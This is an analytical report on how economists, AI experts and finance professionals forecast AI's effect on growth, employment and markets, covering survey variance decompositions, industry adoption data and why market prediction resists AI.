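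A low growth forecast can reflect a belief that AI will be extremely powerful. One economist worried that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, causing a catastrophe that would reduce growth to zero. Others thought that rapid progress might cause unrest or lead many people to stop working, which would also reduce output.

The economists' forecasts for total factor productivity depend partly on how the gains from AI are counted. AI needs data centres, chips and power stations, so many economists expected much of the gain to be counted as extra capital per worker rather than as higher total factor productivity. The economists' median forecast is that total factor productivity will grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030 and 1.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with about 1% now. Some compared AI to the computer boom of the late 1990s, which added about 0.65 percentage points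 a year to growth for a time and then faded.

According to Karger and colleagues, respondents whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all these obstacles. Economists in general agreed that AI could add most to growth through research, so a central disagreement is whether AI will speed up science enough, and soon enough, to show in the national accounts. Some of the high forecasters doubted that gross domestic product (GDP, the usual measure of output) would still be useful in a world that had changed so much, and wondered, for example, whether it would include an economy that had expanded into space.

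Superforecasters relied mainly on past growth rates, while AI policy professionals mentioned the risk of an investment bubble more often than any other group. Few of the reasons economists gave for modest growth were about AI failing to improve. This fits the idea that the dispute is about the economy, although people can choose a number close to the historical trend and think of reasons for it afterwards.

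### Cunningham's argument

Cunningham thought that forecasters disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, and much less about its current effect on the economy, how quickly it would spread, or how well its output could replace what people produce.

The best-known forecasts fit this description. Acemoglu estimated 0.07% a year by assuming that AI will take over a limited set of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh calculated 18% growth by assuming that it will do all work within 20 years. Acemoglu's figure would be far higher if he assumed full automation. Karger and colleagues accept that such differences can be partly reconciled, because the economists involved agree about how automation raises output.

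However, a published forecast often follows from one assumption about AI, which its author may not believe. Researchers also choose different assumptions to study different cases, so the assumptions about AI in their papers are bound to differ widely. It is harder to tell from the papers what the same researchers would predict if they all had to consider the same AI. The survey's scenarios were meant to find that out.

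### How to separate the two kinds of disagreement

To explain their method, Karger and colleagues imagined two forecasters, here called Ann and Ben.

| | Probability of rapid AI progress | Expected growth if progress is rapid | Expected growth if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Ben | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Ann's overall forecast is 0.4 × 8.0 + 0.6 × 2.0, or 4.4%, and Ben's is 0.1 × 6.0 + 0.9 × 2.4, or about 2.8%. They disagree mainly about AI. If Ben adopted Ann's 40% probability but kept his own growth figures, his forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing most of the gap. If he adopted her growth figures but kept his 10%, it would fall slightly, to 2.6%.

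When there are dozens of forecasters, researchers use a more general method that divides the variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, into four parts. Two parts come from each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen and how fast the economy would grow in it. The other two come from disagreement between people about how likely each scenario is and how fast the economy would grow within the same scenario.

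In this example, Ann and Ben are also unsure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 if it isn't. Uncertainty about which scenario will happen then accounts for 78% of the variance, and uncertainty within the scenarios for 8%. Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounts for 11%, and disagreement about growth within them for 3%. Disagreement about the probabilities therefore accounts for more of the variance than disagreement about growth, so Cunningham would be right about Ann and Ben.

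The part due to disagreement about the scenarios has a simple formula:

(variance of the probabilities) × (difference in average growth between the scenarios)²

Ann's and Ben's probabilities each lie 0.15 from their average, so the variance of their probabilities is 0.15², or 0.0225. Average growth is 7.6% in the rapid scenario and about 2.2% otherwise. Each average gives more weight to the forecaster who considers that scenario more likely. The difference is 5.36 points, and its square is about 28.7. Multiplying this by 0.0225 gives about 0.65, which is 11% of the total variance of about 6.05.

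Because the formula multiplies the two factors, people can disagree completely about how fast AI will advance with little effect on their growth forecasts, as long as they all think faster AI would make little difference to growth.

### What the survey found

Karger and colleagues applied this method to the real forecasts, with these results:

| Source of variance | Economists: growth to 2030 | Economists: growth to 2050 | AI experts: growth to 2050 |
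|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

For growth up to 2030, disagreement about which scenario will happen makes up 0.3% of the total, compared with 16.1% for disagreement about what would follow. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty about growth.

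Judging by the total spread of the forecasts, these shares imply that an economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario is typically about 1.3 percentage points. Economists who assume the same scenario differ from one another by about 0.6 points, and their disagreement about how likely each scenario is changes their forecasts by less than 0.1 points.

The last figure is so small because, on average, the economists expect rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth up to 2030. If one economist gives rapid progress a 20% probability and another gives it 7%, that 13-point difference creates a gap of only about 0.13 points between their growth forecasts.

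A simple comparison without this method gives a similar result. Some economists consider rapid progress more likely than their typical colleague does. They tend to forecast only slightly higher growth than the others, and the two groups' forecasts largely overlap.

Accounts of the study sometimes exaggerate the disagreement about AI. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a Twitter thread that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Most of that 5.2% is each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and this uncertainty would remain even if all the economists agreed on the odds.

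The pattern also holds when the researchers pool the forecasts of economists and AI experts, so that differences between the two groups count as disagreement. For growth in the late 2040s, disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario then accounts for 26.3% of the variance, while disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounts for 0.3%.

### How far to trust the result

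The method divides the future into only two cases, rapid progress and everything else. The survey collected a full range of outcomes only for the unconditional and rapid cases, so the researchers had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagree most about those two. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the calculation wrongly counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about the economy.

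This error is probably small. Economists expect growth up to 2030 to be 0.6 points higher if AI progress is moderate (2.6%) than if it is slow (2.0%). If their probabilities for slow progress typically vary by about 30 percentage points, their growth forecasts would vary by about 0.2 points as a result. Counting this variation as disagreement about AI would raise that disagreement's share of the variance from 0.3% to about 2%, still far below the share for disagreement about the economy.

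The scenarios also combine several kinds of AI. Two economists might both assume rapid progress, but one might imagine highly capable software with few useful robots, while the other imagines robots in every factory. If they then forecast different growth rates, part of their disagreement is about AI. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the rapid scenario in their explanations mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

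The dates of the questions are a bigger problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers 2025 to 2029. Even if AI advanced rapidly, much of its effect would come after 2029. The first of the five years was also over, or nearly over, when people answered. If the economy grew by 2.4% a year from 2025 to 2027, it would have to grow by more than 4.5% a year in 2028 and 2029 to average the 3.3% that economists expect after rapid progress. Their forecast is therefore bolder than it looks. For the early 2030s, the gap between the scenarios might be wider than one point, which would make disagreement about AI more important than it seems here.

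The growth question for the late 2040s has the opposite problem, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. An AI expert who expects 15 more years of fast progress and an economist who expects AI to level off might choose the same scenario for 2030 and still disagree about AI in 2045. The calculation would count this as a disagreement about the economy. Even if progress is slow up to 2030, AI experts expect growth of 2.6% in the late 2040s, compared with the economists' 2.0%, perhaps because they expect AI to catch up later. Some of the gap between 3.5% and 5.3% may therefore reflect different expectations about AI. This is the best reason to think the survey understates Cunningham's case.

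The researchers also suspect that people stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. Someone looking at a chart showing decades of 2% or 3% growth may hesitate to enter 9%, whatever the scenario. This would narrow the gap between forecasts for the different scenarios and make disagreement about AI look less important.

The gap would have to be much wider to reverse the finding for 2030. For disagreement about AI to match disagreement about the economy, the economists would have to expect rapid progress to add about seven percentage points to growth instead of one, with their other answers unchanged. That would mean growth of more than 9% a year.

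Some people in the AI industry expect growth of that order or far more. Besides Amodei's 10–15%, Moll and Imas cite the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The survey had too few AI company staff to represent such views. The researchers also counted any growth forecast above 10% as 10% when they combined the forecasts, to stop extreme forecasts from dominating the result.

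The survey is therefore good evidence about disagreement among economists, but much weaker evidence about their dispute with the most bullish AI insiders. Suppose an economist expects growth of 3.3% after rapid progress and an insider expects 15%. If both imagine the same AI, they disagree about the economy. But the rapid scenario has no upper limit, so the insider may be imagining AI far beyond anything it describes. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme expectations. A fourth scenario, describing AI well beyond the rapid one, would help show how much of the insiders' optimism depends on such AI.

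### Do they agree about jobs?

Anthropic found that its staff and the public link automation to unemployment in much the same way, which appears to support Cunningham. But the company did not compare its staff with economists, and it asked about unemployment rather than growth.

Karger and colleagues made that comparison using the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. If AI progress is rapid, the typical economist expects it to fall to 55% by 2050, and the typical AI expert expects 54%. The two groups therefore largely agree about how many people would leave the labour force if AI became that capable, as we would expect from Anthropic's finding, though views differ widely within each group.

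The economists' forecast implies that rapid AI progress would remove about 10 million people from the labour force. Participation would fall anyway as the population ages, so to separate the two effects, the researchers compared the 55.0% participation rate that economists expect if progress is rapid with the 59.2% they expect if it is slow. The difference of 4.2 points, applied to about 270 million people aged 16 and over, is about 11 million people, which the researchers rounded down.

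The two groups disagree more about pay and unemployment. This table shows their median forecasts for 2050, assuming rapid progress:

| | Recent level | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.2% (August 2026) | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55% (2025) | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 (2023) | $100,000 | $95,000 |

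Economists expect millions of people to leave the labour force but unemployment to rise only a little, because people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. AI experts expect a faster-growing economy but a lower income for the typical household, so they must expect more of the gains to go to others. The two groups agree about labour force participation but disagree about growth and who would benefit from it. This weakens the support Anthropic's result gives Cunningham's broader claim.

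The groups also want different policies. Guaranteeing everyone a government-funded job has the support of 13.7% of economists, compared with 34.6% of AI experts and 57.1% of the public. Economists and the public gave similar unconditional forecasts for growth and participation, so their disagreement about a job guarantee probably comes more from their values or their views on how such programmes work than from their forecasts.

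### Did views change during 2026?

LEAP gave its members a shorter version of the survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026, as the main survey was ending. The LEAP respondents considered rapid progress more likely than the main survey's respondents did.

| Median answer | Main survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Economists: probability of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts: probability of rapid progress | 15% | 23% |
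| Economists: growth to 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts: growth to 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists: growth to 2050, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| AI experts: growth to 2050, unconditional | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Part of the difference may be due to new AI models released during the winter. But the two surveys had different respondents, so comparing them can't show that anyone changed their mind. LEAP, for example, recruited economists who specialise in AI, while most of the economists in the main survey work on growth and technology more broadly.

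It does show that one group can give rapid progress twice the probability as another and still forecast the same growth up to 2030. This is what we would expect from the main survey's results, because if rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten percentage points adds only about 0.1 points to the forecast.

LEAP also surveyed 51 computer scientists, who gave rapid progress a median probability of 15%, compared with the economists' 20%. But if it does happen, they expect growth of 5.0% a year up to 2030, compared with the economists' 3.0%, and only half of adults to be in the labour force by 2050.

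Other evidence of a change is less precise. In 2025 the Clark Center, which regularly polls leading American economists, asked whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. Most agreed that it would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. Answers to such general questions can't be compared directly with growth forecasts.

Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes an article by Ben Casselman, chief economics correspondent of the *New York Times*, who noticed a "subtle change" in what economists were saying in early 2026. Most still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market, but they had begun to take the possibility seriously and to worry that policymakers were not ready. Casselman drew partly on the survey by Karger and colleagues, so his article isn't fully independent evidence. Economists could also have become more worried without changing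 their growth forecasts, because people can worry about outcomes they consider unlikely. Both surveys ended by early March, so neither can show how economists have responded to AI's progress since then.

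## What people in finance and other industries say, and how much they use AI

Finance uses AI more than most industries do, although people often call it sceptical about AI. In the spring of 2026, 33.9% of American finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with 19.8% of all firms, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). That summer, about three-quarters of the bank executives in an international survey expected AI to make credit or risk decisions by itself within five years. A banker can expect this and still doubt that AI will pay for itself, that shares in AI companies are worth their price, or that the economy will grow much faster.

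### Use by industry

The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The software developer Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that each round goes to 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses, so a firm answers at most once every twelve weeks. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", but it now covers "any business function", including marketing and personnel. A chart that joins the old and new figures would show a jump in adoption partly caused by the new wording.

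Besides the May figures, the table includes two later sets of Census figures. The rates for three office-based industries, probably from the summer, come from Poets&Quants for Undergrads, an education news site. The health care and all-firm figures cover 21 September to 4 October and come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Industry | Firms using AI, to 3 May 2026 | Later in 2026 |
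|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | 43.7% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | – | 37.6% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 36.0% |
| Health care and social assistance | – | 27.6% |
| Retail | about 14% | – |
| All firms | 19.8% | 24.6% |

In AI use, finance is much closer to the information industry than to the average firm. Manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers were below the average last winter, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Census: AI Adoption Accelerating Across U.S. Businesses*. Health care was barely above it in November 2025, at 18.1% against 17.3%, but the gap has since widened.

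No single category here matches "technology". The information industry includes publishers, broadcasters and film studios as well as software companies, while professional services includes law firms, accountants and engineers as well as firms that write custom software. The 37.6% therefore doesn't measure the share of law firms that use AI, and the gap between information and finance only approximates the gap between technology and finance.

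The rates also count every firm equally, so a two-person insurance agency counts as much as a bank with 200,000 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that only 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% used it, so very large financial firms were at most about ten percentage points behind those in the other two industries.

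The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) uses surveys of workers to compare how many people use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in their jobs in finance, professional services, health care, manufacturing and retail. Use is highest in finance and professional services, and has grown fastest in manufacturing. C&S Finance Group's *Federal Reserve Analysis Finds 18% of US Firms Use AI*, a consultancy's account of the analysis, puts the share at 63% in finance and 62% in professional services, compared with 41% of all workers in November 2025. The comparison leaves out the information industry, so it doesn't show whether bankers use AI more than software engineers do.

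In Britain, estimates of AI use in finance vary widely between surveys. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of financial firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from a few months later that found a rate of only 21% in finance and real estate, compared with 16% across the economy.

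Firm size probably explains much of that difference, since large British firms are more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI. The regulators' survey also counted every kind of machine learning, including the statistical models banks use to spot fraud. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, made up only 17% of the uses it found. The survey covered 118 firms, and nearly half of those using AI said they only partly understood it, as Finextra reports in *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The survey is two years old, so it is better evidence that British finance adopted AI early than of how much AI it uses today.

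Measures that don't separate industries vary even more widely. In September 2026, 55.9% of the American businesses in Ramp's payment data paid for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly. More than a third of those respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Comparing a figure for banks from one survey with a figure for software firms from another could therefore mislead readers about which industry is ahead.

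### How much the users use it

A firm that uses AI may use it very little. In the Census working paper, 57% of the American firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* describes most use as still "largely experimental".

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, have built their work around AI agents. An executive and an engineer who both say that their company "uses AI" may therefore have very different experience of it.

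Companies' plans suggest steady growth in AI use rather than a sudden change. In May, about 39% of finance firms and 42% of information firms expected to be using AI within six months. Finance firms had given a similar answer six months earlier, so some of their plans seem to have been delayed. Across the economy, plans have sometimes been accurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms planned in early 2025 to use AI within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June. This is a reason to take companies' short-term plans seriously, but those plans offer little evidence of what companies expect for 2031.

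### Four kinds of scepticism

Someone in finance whom colleagues call an AI sceptic may doubt any of these claims:

- AI is useful at work.
- Companies that spend money on AI will earn it back.
- Shares in AI companies are worth what they cost.
- AI will greatly change the economy.

Only the last of these is a doubt about transformative AI. The first two are indirectly relevant, because firms are unlikely to reorganise around a tool that doesn't help them or costs too much. The third can be true or false whatever happens to the economy.

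### Usefulness: what bank executives expect

FT Longitude, a research company owned by the *Financial Times*, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* reports that 10% said AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their banks, and 76% expected it to do so within five years, including 25% who expected it within two. The typical executive therefore expects this to happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

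The executives who gave these answers evidently see some use for AI. Banks have used computer models to score loan applications for decades, and some executives may have been thinking of a modest extension of those models. But if most had understood the question that way, more than 10% would probably have said their banks already did it.

SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, sponsored the survey. Sponsors have an interest in which questions and executives a survey includes, though this does not make the answers false. An executive who runs a bank's AI programme is likely to expect more from AI than one who runs its branches. The result is reasonable evidence that many senior bankers expect AI to take on important decisions, but weaker evidence that the share is exactly 76%.

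When asked what limited autonomous decisions, 79% of the executives named a lack of trust in the quality of their data, and 77% named regulation or compliance. A risk officer who won't let AI approve loans because half the customer records are out of date distrusts the data, and she might hand over the decisions as soon as the bank updates the records.

Some banks seem more willing to use AI than ready to control it. In the survey, 63% of executives said they would consider a less transparent model if it performed better, but only 18% said their banks had fully working governance for AI models. Almost all (92%) said at least one model ran outside their bank's formal controls, and 42% said their banks had no "kill switch" to limit damage if a model crossed preset boundaries. Marilin Pikaro of the European Banking Authority, a regulator, responded that "ambition should match its capacity."

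The survey report attributes the willingness to use less-governed models partly to fear of missing out. This is a reason for caution about all adoption figures, since a bank may buy AI because its directors believe in it, or because they worry about explaining to shareholders why a rival has it and they don't.

### Returns: what companies have gained so far

Executives have more reason to doubt AI's returns than its usefulness. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and 44% said their organisations were scaling AI across the business, but only 37% reported a positive effect on earnings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains*).

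Yotzov and colleagues found even less effect, with nine in ten of the executives they surveyed reporting that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. The two results are compatible, because McKinsey's respondents were more likely to work for very large organisations and answered later, after more capable models had come out. Earnings can also rise without a change in productivity, for instance if AI helps a company set higher prices.

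Finance chiefs also have to control spending on AI. Most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if it went over budget, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026). Many AI services charge by the amount of computing a customer uses, so an agent that runs all weekend can keep adding to the bill. A finance chief who asks for tighter limits after such a bill may sound sceptical of AI, but is responding to heavy use of it.

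A low return so far could mean that AI can't do enough, or that companies haven't yet changed enough to benefit. Executives who spoke to Peck for *AI's anti-change agents* (2026) favoured the second explanation. They said that businesses were spending billions of dollars on AI tools for workers, but that most had not worked out what to do next.

### Obstacles inside companies

The most detailed evidence on that point comes from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026). Wilmers, McCrory and a third researcher conducted 66 face-to-face interviews at 58 American companies and catalogued nearly 300 uses of AI. The companies included hedge funds, law firms, manufacturers and trucking companies (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026). All were Anthropic customers, so the study excluded companies that had never bought AI or had tried it and given up. The researchers chose the companies for variety,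 not to represent the economy.

The interviewees mentioned these obstacles most and least often, according to a count in AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026):

| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Too much AI output to review | 49 |
| Resistance from employees | 43 |
| Need for experts to review and test | 42 |
| Sceptical customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

Review can limit how much a firm gains from AI. Suppose a firm's junior analysts write 40 reports a week, and a senior partner spends her whole week checking them, at an hour each. If AI lets the analysts write 200 reports, the partner can still check only 40. The firm sells no more reports unless it finds more reviewers, checks less carefully or trusts the AI to do some of the checking. The analysts would truthfully report that AI had made them five times faster, while the finance chief, also truthfully,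 would report no effect on revenue.

About 55% of the uses raised output or quality, while about 19% brought no business value. In roughly a quarter of those failures, checking the AI's work used up the time the AI had saved. Failures are probably more common among companies in general, since these companies were all still paying for Claude.

AI Founders argues that a better model would only lengthen the queue for review, because it would produce more work to check. That would be true if people had to check each piece just as closely, but they check closely because they expect to find mistakes. A more reliable model would need less checking, as a trusted colleague does. The review problem is therefore partly a limit of today's technology. It could shrink quickly in tasks where a computer can test the result, such as some programming, and more slowly where only an experienced person can judge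 it.

Other obstacles had much less to do with what AI can do. A law firm's head office built automations that its lawyers hardly used. A director at a hotel services company explained why giving individuals AI tools often achieves little: "The individual doesn't have the authority to change the work." For example, an employee can use AI to write a purchase request in two minutes instead of twenty, but if three managers still have to sign it, the goods arrive on the same day as before.

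The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. Some companies gave one person responsibility for a whole process that several people had shared. Others moved staff to work that AI could not do, such as reviewing code or making sales decisions. Such changes take time and meet opposition, which supports the economists who expect AI to spread slowly. They also support the AI company staff who expect large gains, because they suggest that many companies have so far made only small gains.

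Regulation came up only four times in these interviews, although 77% of the bank executives named it as a barrier. The difference probably comes from both the industry and the method. A bank may have to explain a refused loan to a regulator, which a publisher does not have to do when it uses AI to draft a press release. The executives in FT Longitude's study were also talking about autonomous decisions, whereas the interviews covered everything from meeting notes to software. Finance firms could therefore use AI heavily for office work and still be slow to let it make their most important decisions.

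Few of the companies had laid off American employees because of AI, but most said they were hiring less. Many had also cut back on contractors, especially abroad. Most uses of AI added value by raising output rather than cutting costs, so a company could report large benefits from AI while its headcount hardly changed.

### Share prices: a different question

Pollsters often ask fund managers whether shares in AI companies are in a bubble. Those who say yes don't necessarily doubt AI itself, because an investor can expect a company to do extremely well and still think its shares are too expensive to buy.

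Suppose a share in an AI company costs $100 and the company earns $2 a year per share. An investor expects these earnings to triple to $6 within five years. By then, she thinks, growth will have slowed and buyers will pay a more ordinary 20 times earnings, or $120. She would gain 20% in five years, about 3.7% a year, which is a low return for the risk. She would call the share overpriced even though she expected the company's profits to triple.

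She might also expect most of the benefit to go to the companies and households that use AI. If several firms sell similar models, they may have to cut prices until little profit remains, even if their customers gain a lot. Railways, for instance, transformed Britain's economy in the nineteenth century, but many people who bought railway shares in the boom of the 1840s lost money.

A fund manager's large holding of AI shares is weak evidence of what the manager expects the economy to look like in 2040. The manager may only be betting that other investors will pay more for the shares next year.

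### Large economic change

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to have a larger, but still modest, effect over the next three years than it had over the last three. On average, they predict that it will raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. These figures are consistent, since a firm that produces 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people produces about 1.5% more per person.

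The gain in output averages a little under 0.3 percentage points a year over three years. That is below the half a point a year that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues seem to attribute to AI, and far below anything that would count as transformative. The total three-year gain is also less than a tenth of the 10% gain by 2030 that the American public forecasts, though the public's figure is inferred and the executives stated theirs directly.

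Forecasts for existing firms are an imperfect guide to the whole economy. They leave out companies that don't exist yet, which may be the ones that use AI best. On the other hand, an executive may expect her firm to grow by taking customers from a rival, which wouldn't raise the country's output. The survey came out in February, before many of this year's most capable models.

Employees in the same study expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over the next three years, while their bosses expected employment to fall. In the Pew survey, by contrast, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. The surveys covered different countries and periods, but people may also expect AI to remove jobs mostly at other companies.

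The executives came from many industries, so their average doesn't show what people in finance expect. But if business leaders in general expect gains this small, bankers' low expectations may not need an explanation specific to finance. Separate results for each industry would be needed to show whether bankers expect less than manufacturers or retailers do.

### Comparing technology with finance

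The claim that people in finance expect less from transformative AI than technology workers do relies on comparing surveys that measure different things. The Census Bureau asks both industries the same question, but it is about AI use rather than expectations. FT Longitude asked bankers about decisions in their own banks. Karger and colleagues asked about economic growth after rapid AI progress, but had no finance group. Most of Anthropic's staff expect unemployment above 12% in 2030, and 76% of bank executives expect autonomous lending or risk decisions, but there is no way to tell from these answers which group expects the larger change.

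Anthropic's August survey comes closest to a direct comparison, but it ranks occupations only on answers about people's own jobs. It could show more if Anthropic also published each occupation's answers about Nobel-level discoveries and unemployment. If one in 40 of the roughly 5,500 adults who were asked about 2030 works in finance, the sample includes about 140 finance workers, enough to detect a 20-point gap between them and technology workers but not a five-point gap.

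## The argument from modelling limits: why markets are harder to predict than code is to write

Some people in finance expect better AI to help investors less than programmers, because they think prices are much harder to predict than code is to write. Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, told an investors' conference in October 2025 that generative AI raised productivity, but "for uncovering alpha it just falls short", according to Bloomberg's *Griffin Says GenAI Fails to Help Hedge Funds Beat Markets (1)* (2025). Alpha is investment return above what the risk taken would normally earn.

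Griffin was describing a result. Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020), in *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?*, gave reasons to expect it. All three worked at AQR, an investment firm that relies on statistical models, and they compared markets with image recognition and self-driving cars. Applied to programming, their argument runs as follows:

- Market data contain little signal (variation that someone could predict) and a great deal of noise (random variation).
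- There are few past returns to learn from, and nobody can produce more by experiment.
- The patterns change over time.
- Traders who find a pattern trade on it, which weakens it.
- A programmer can usually test at once whether code works, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a strategy does.
- A more capable model therefore gains less in markets than in programming.

### Little signal and few observations

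Israel and colleagues estimate that the average share returns about 5% a year more than cash, but its returns have a standard deviation of nearly 40%. In any one year, luck matters far more than the expected return. Even for the whole stock market, the standard deviation is nearly four times the expected return above cash.

Prediction removes very little of this randomness. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), Gu, Kelly and Xiu tried many methods on decades of data about US shares. Their best neural networks explained about 0.4% of the monthly variation in individual shares' returns, which means the correlation between forecast and outcome was about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004). A forecaster with that correlation would be right about 52% of the time on whether a share will do better or worse than average, while someone sorting photographs of cats from dogs would be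 right nearly 100% of the time.

Financial data are also scarcer than the term "big data" suggests. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, has about 61 million parameters (numbers that training adjusts), and setting that many requires an enormous number of examples. An investor who trades currencies or government bonds once a month has only a few hundred past returns for each. Thousands of shares together provide a few hundred thousand returns, but shares tend to rise and fall together, so many of these returns repeat the same information.

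Satellite images and web traffic give a model more inputs for predicting returns, but they don't increase the number of past returns it can learn from. A company that needs more data to improve its self-driving car can drive it another 100,000 miles, but an investor can't produce another century of monthly returns on demand.

Looking further ahead makes returns more predictable but leaves even fewer cases to study. Israel and colleagues show this with one well-known predictor, the price of US shares relative to their average earnings over ten years:

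| Forecast horizon | Variation in returns explained | Separate periods, 1926–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5% | 1,115 |
| 1 year | 7.7% | 93 |
| 3 years | 28.3% | 31 |
| 5 years | 29.6% | 19 |

The figure of nearly 30% comes from only 19 periods, and it measures how well the predictor fits past data rather than how well it would have forecast the future.

### How long skill takes to show

Investors often judge a strategy by its return-to-risk ratio, which is its average yearly return above cash divided by the standard deviation of that return. To judge whether the average could be luck, statisticians use the t-statistic, which for a strategy with steady odds is roughly

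t = return-to-risk ratio × √(number of years)

By convention, a t-statistic must be at least 2 to count as evidence of skill. A strategy with a ratio of 0.5, which is respectable, needs 16 years to reach that threshold, because 0.5 × √16 = 2. A strategy with a ratio of 1 needs four years, and one with a ratio of 2 needs one year. A single share with the average return and risk given above has a ratio of about 0.125, so it would take about 250 years to establish that it beats cash.

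Even this standard is too weak for researchers who try many strategies. Of 1,000 strategies with no merit, about 23 will reach a t-statistic of 2 by luck. Academics have published more than 300 factors that supposedly predict share returns, and many fail on new data, according to *6. Signal and Noise*. AI makes this problem worse in one respect, since it can propose and test a thousand strategies in an afternoon with no more market history to test them on.

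### Patterns that change, and traders who change them

The 16-year calculation assumes that the pattern lasts that long. If a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 works for eight years and then stops, its t-statistic will typically have reached about 1.4, so the investor will still be unsure whether the pattern was real.

*Baselines for applying machine learning to investing*, an article about a checklist by the finance researchers Campbell Harvey, Rob Arnott and Harry Markowitz, contrasts investing, where the ground rules change, with the natural sciences, where they stay the same. Researchers still accept this point, and *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) describes a consensus that how predictable returns are depends on the state of the market.

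Some of the changes come from outside the market, such as a new technology or central bank policy, and others come from the traders themselves. Suppose a trader learns that a $100 share will be worth $103 next month. Her purchases push the price up, and she keeps buying until it reaches $102.80, when the remaining gain no longer covers her costs. A model trained on later prices can then predict a gain of only about 0.2%, instead of the 3% available to her. Most of the share's later price movement will come from unexpected news.

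AQR's *Machine Learning Why Finance Is Different* contrasts markets, which change as investors learn to predict them, with image recognition, where "cats don't begin morphing into dogs once the algorithm becomes good at cat recognition". Code is similar to image recognition in this respect, since a correct sorting program still works after a rival company writes one too.

### Why a better model helps programmers more

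A programmer who asks AI for code to sort invoices can run it on a hundred sample invoices and see within seconds whether it fails. The AI can run the same test, correct its mistake and try again, and its developers can train it on millions of such attempts. Code can pass every test and still have a security hole or do something customers don't want, but tests give far more feedback than an investor gets from one more month of returns.

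Gu, Kelly and Xiu found that networks with relatively few layers predicted returns best. Larger networks can represent more complicated patterns, but market data is so noisy that they tend to learn chance patterns in past data. This supports the claim that more powerful models are little better at predicting markets, at least when they learn only from market data.

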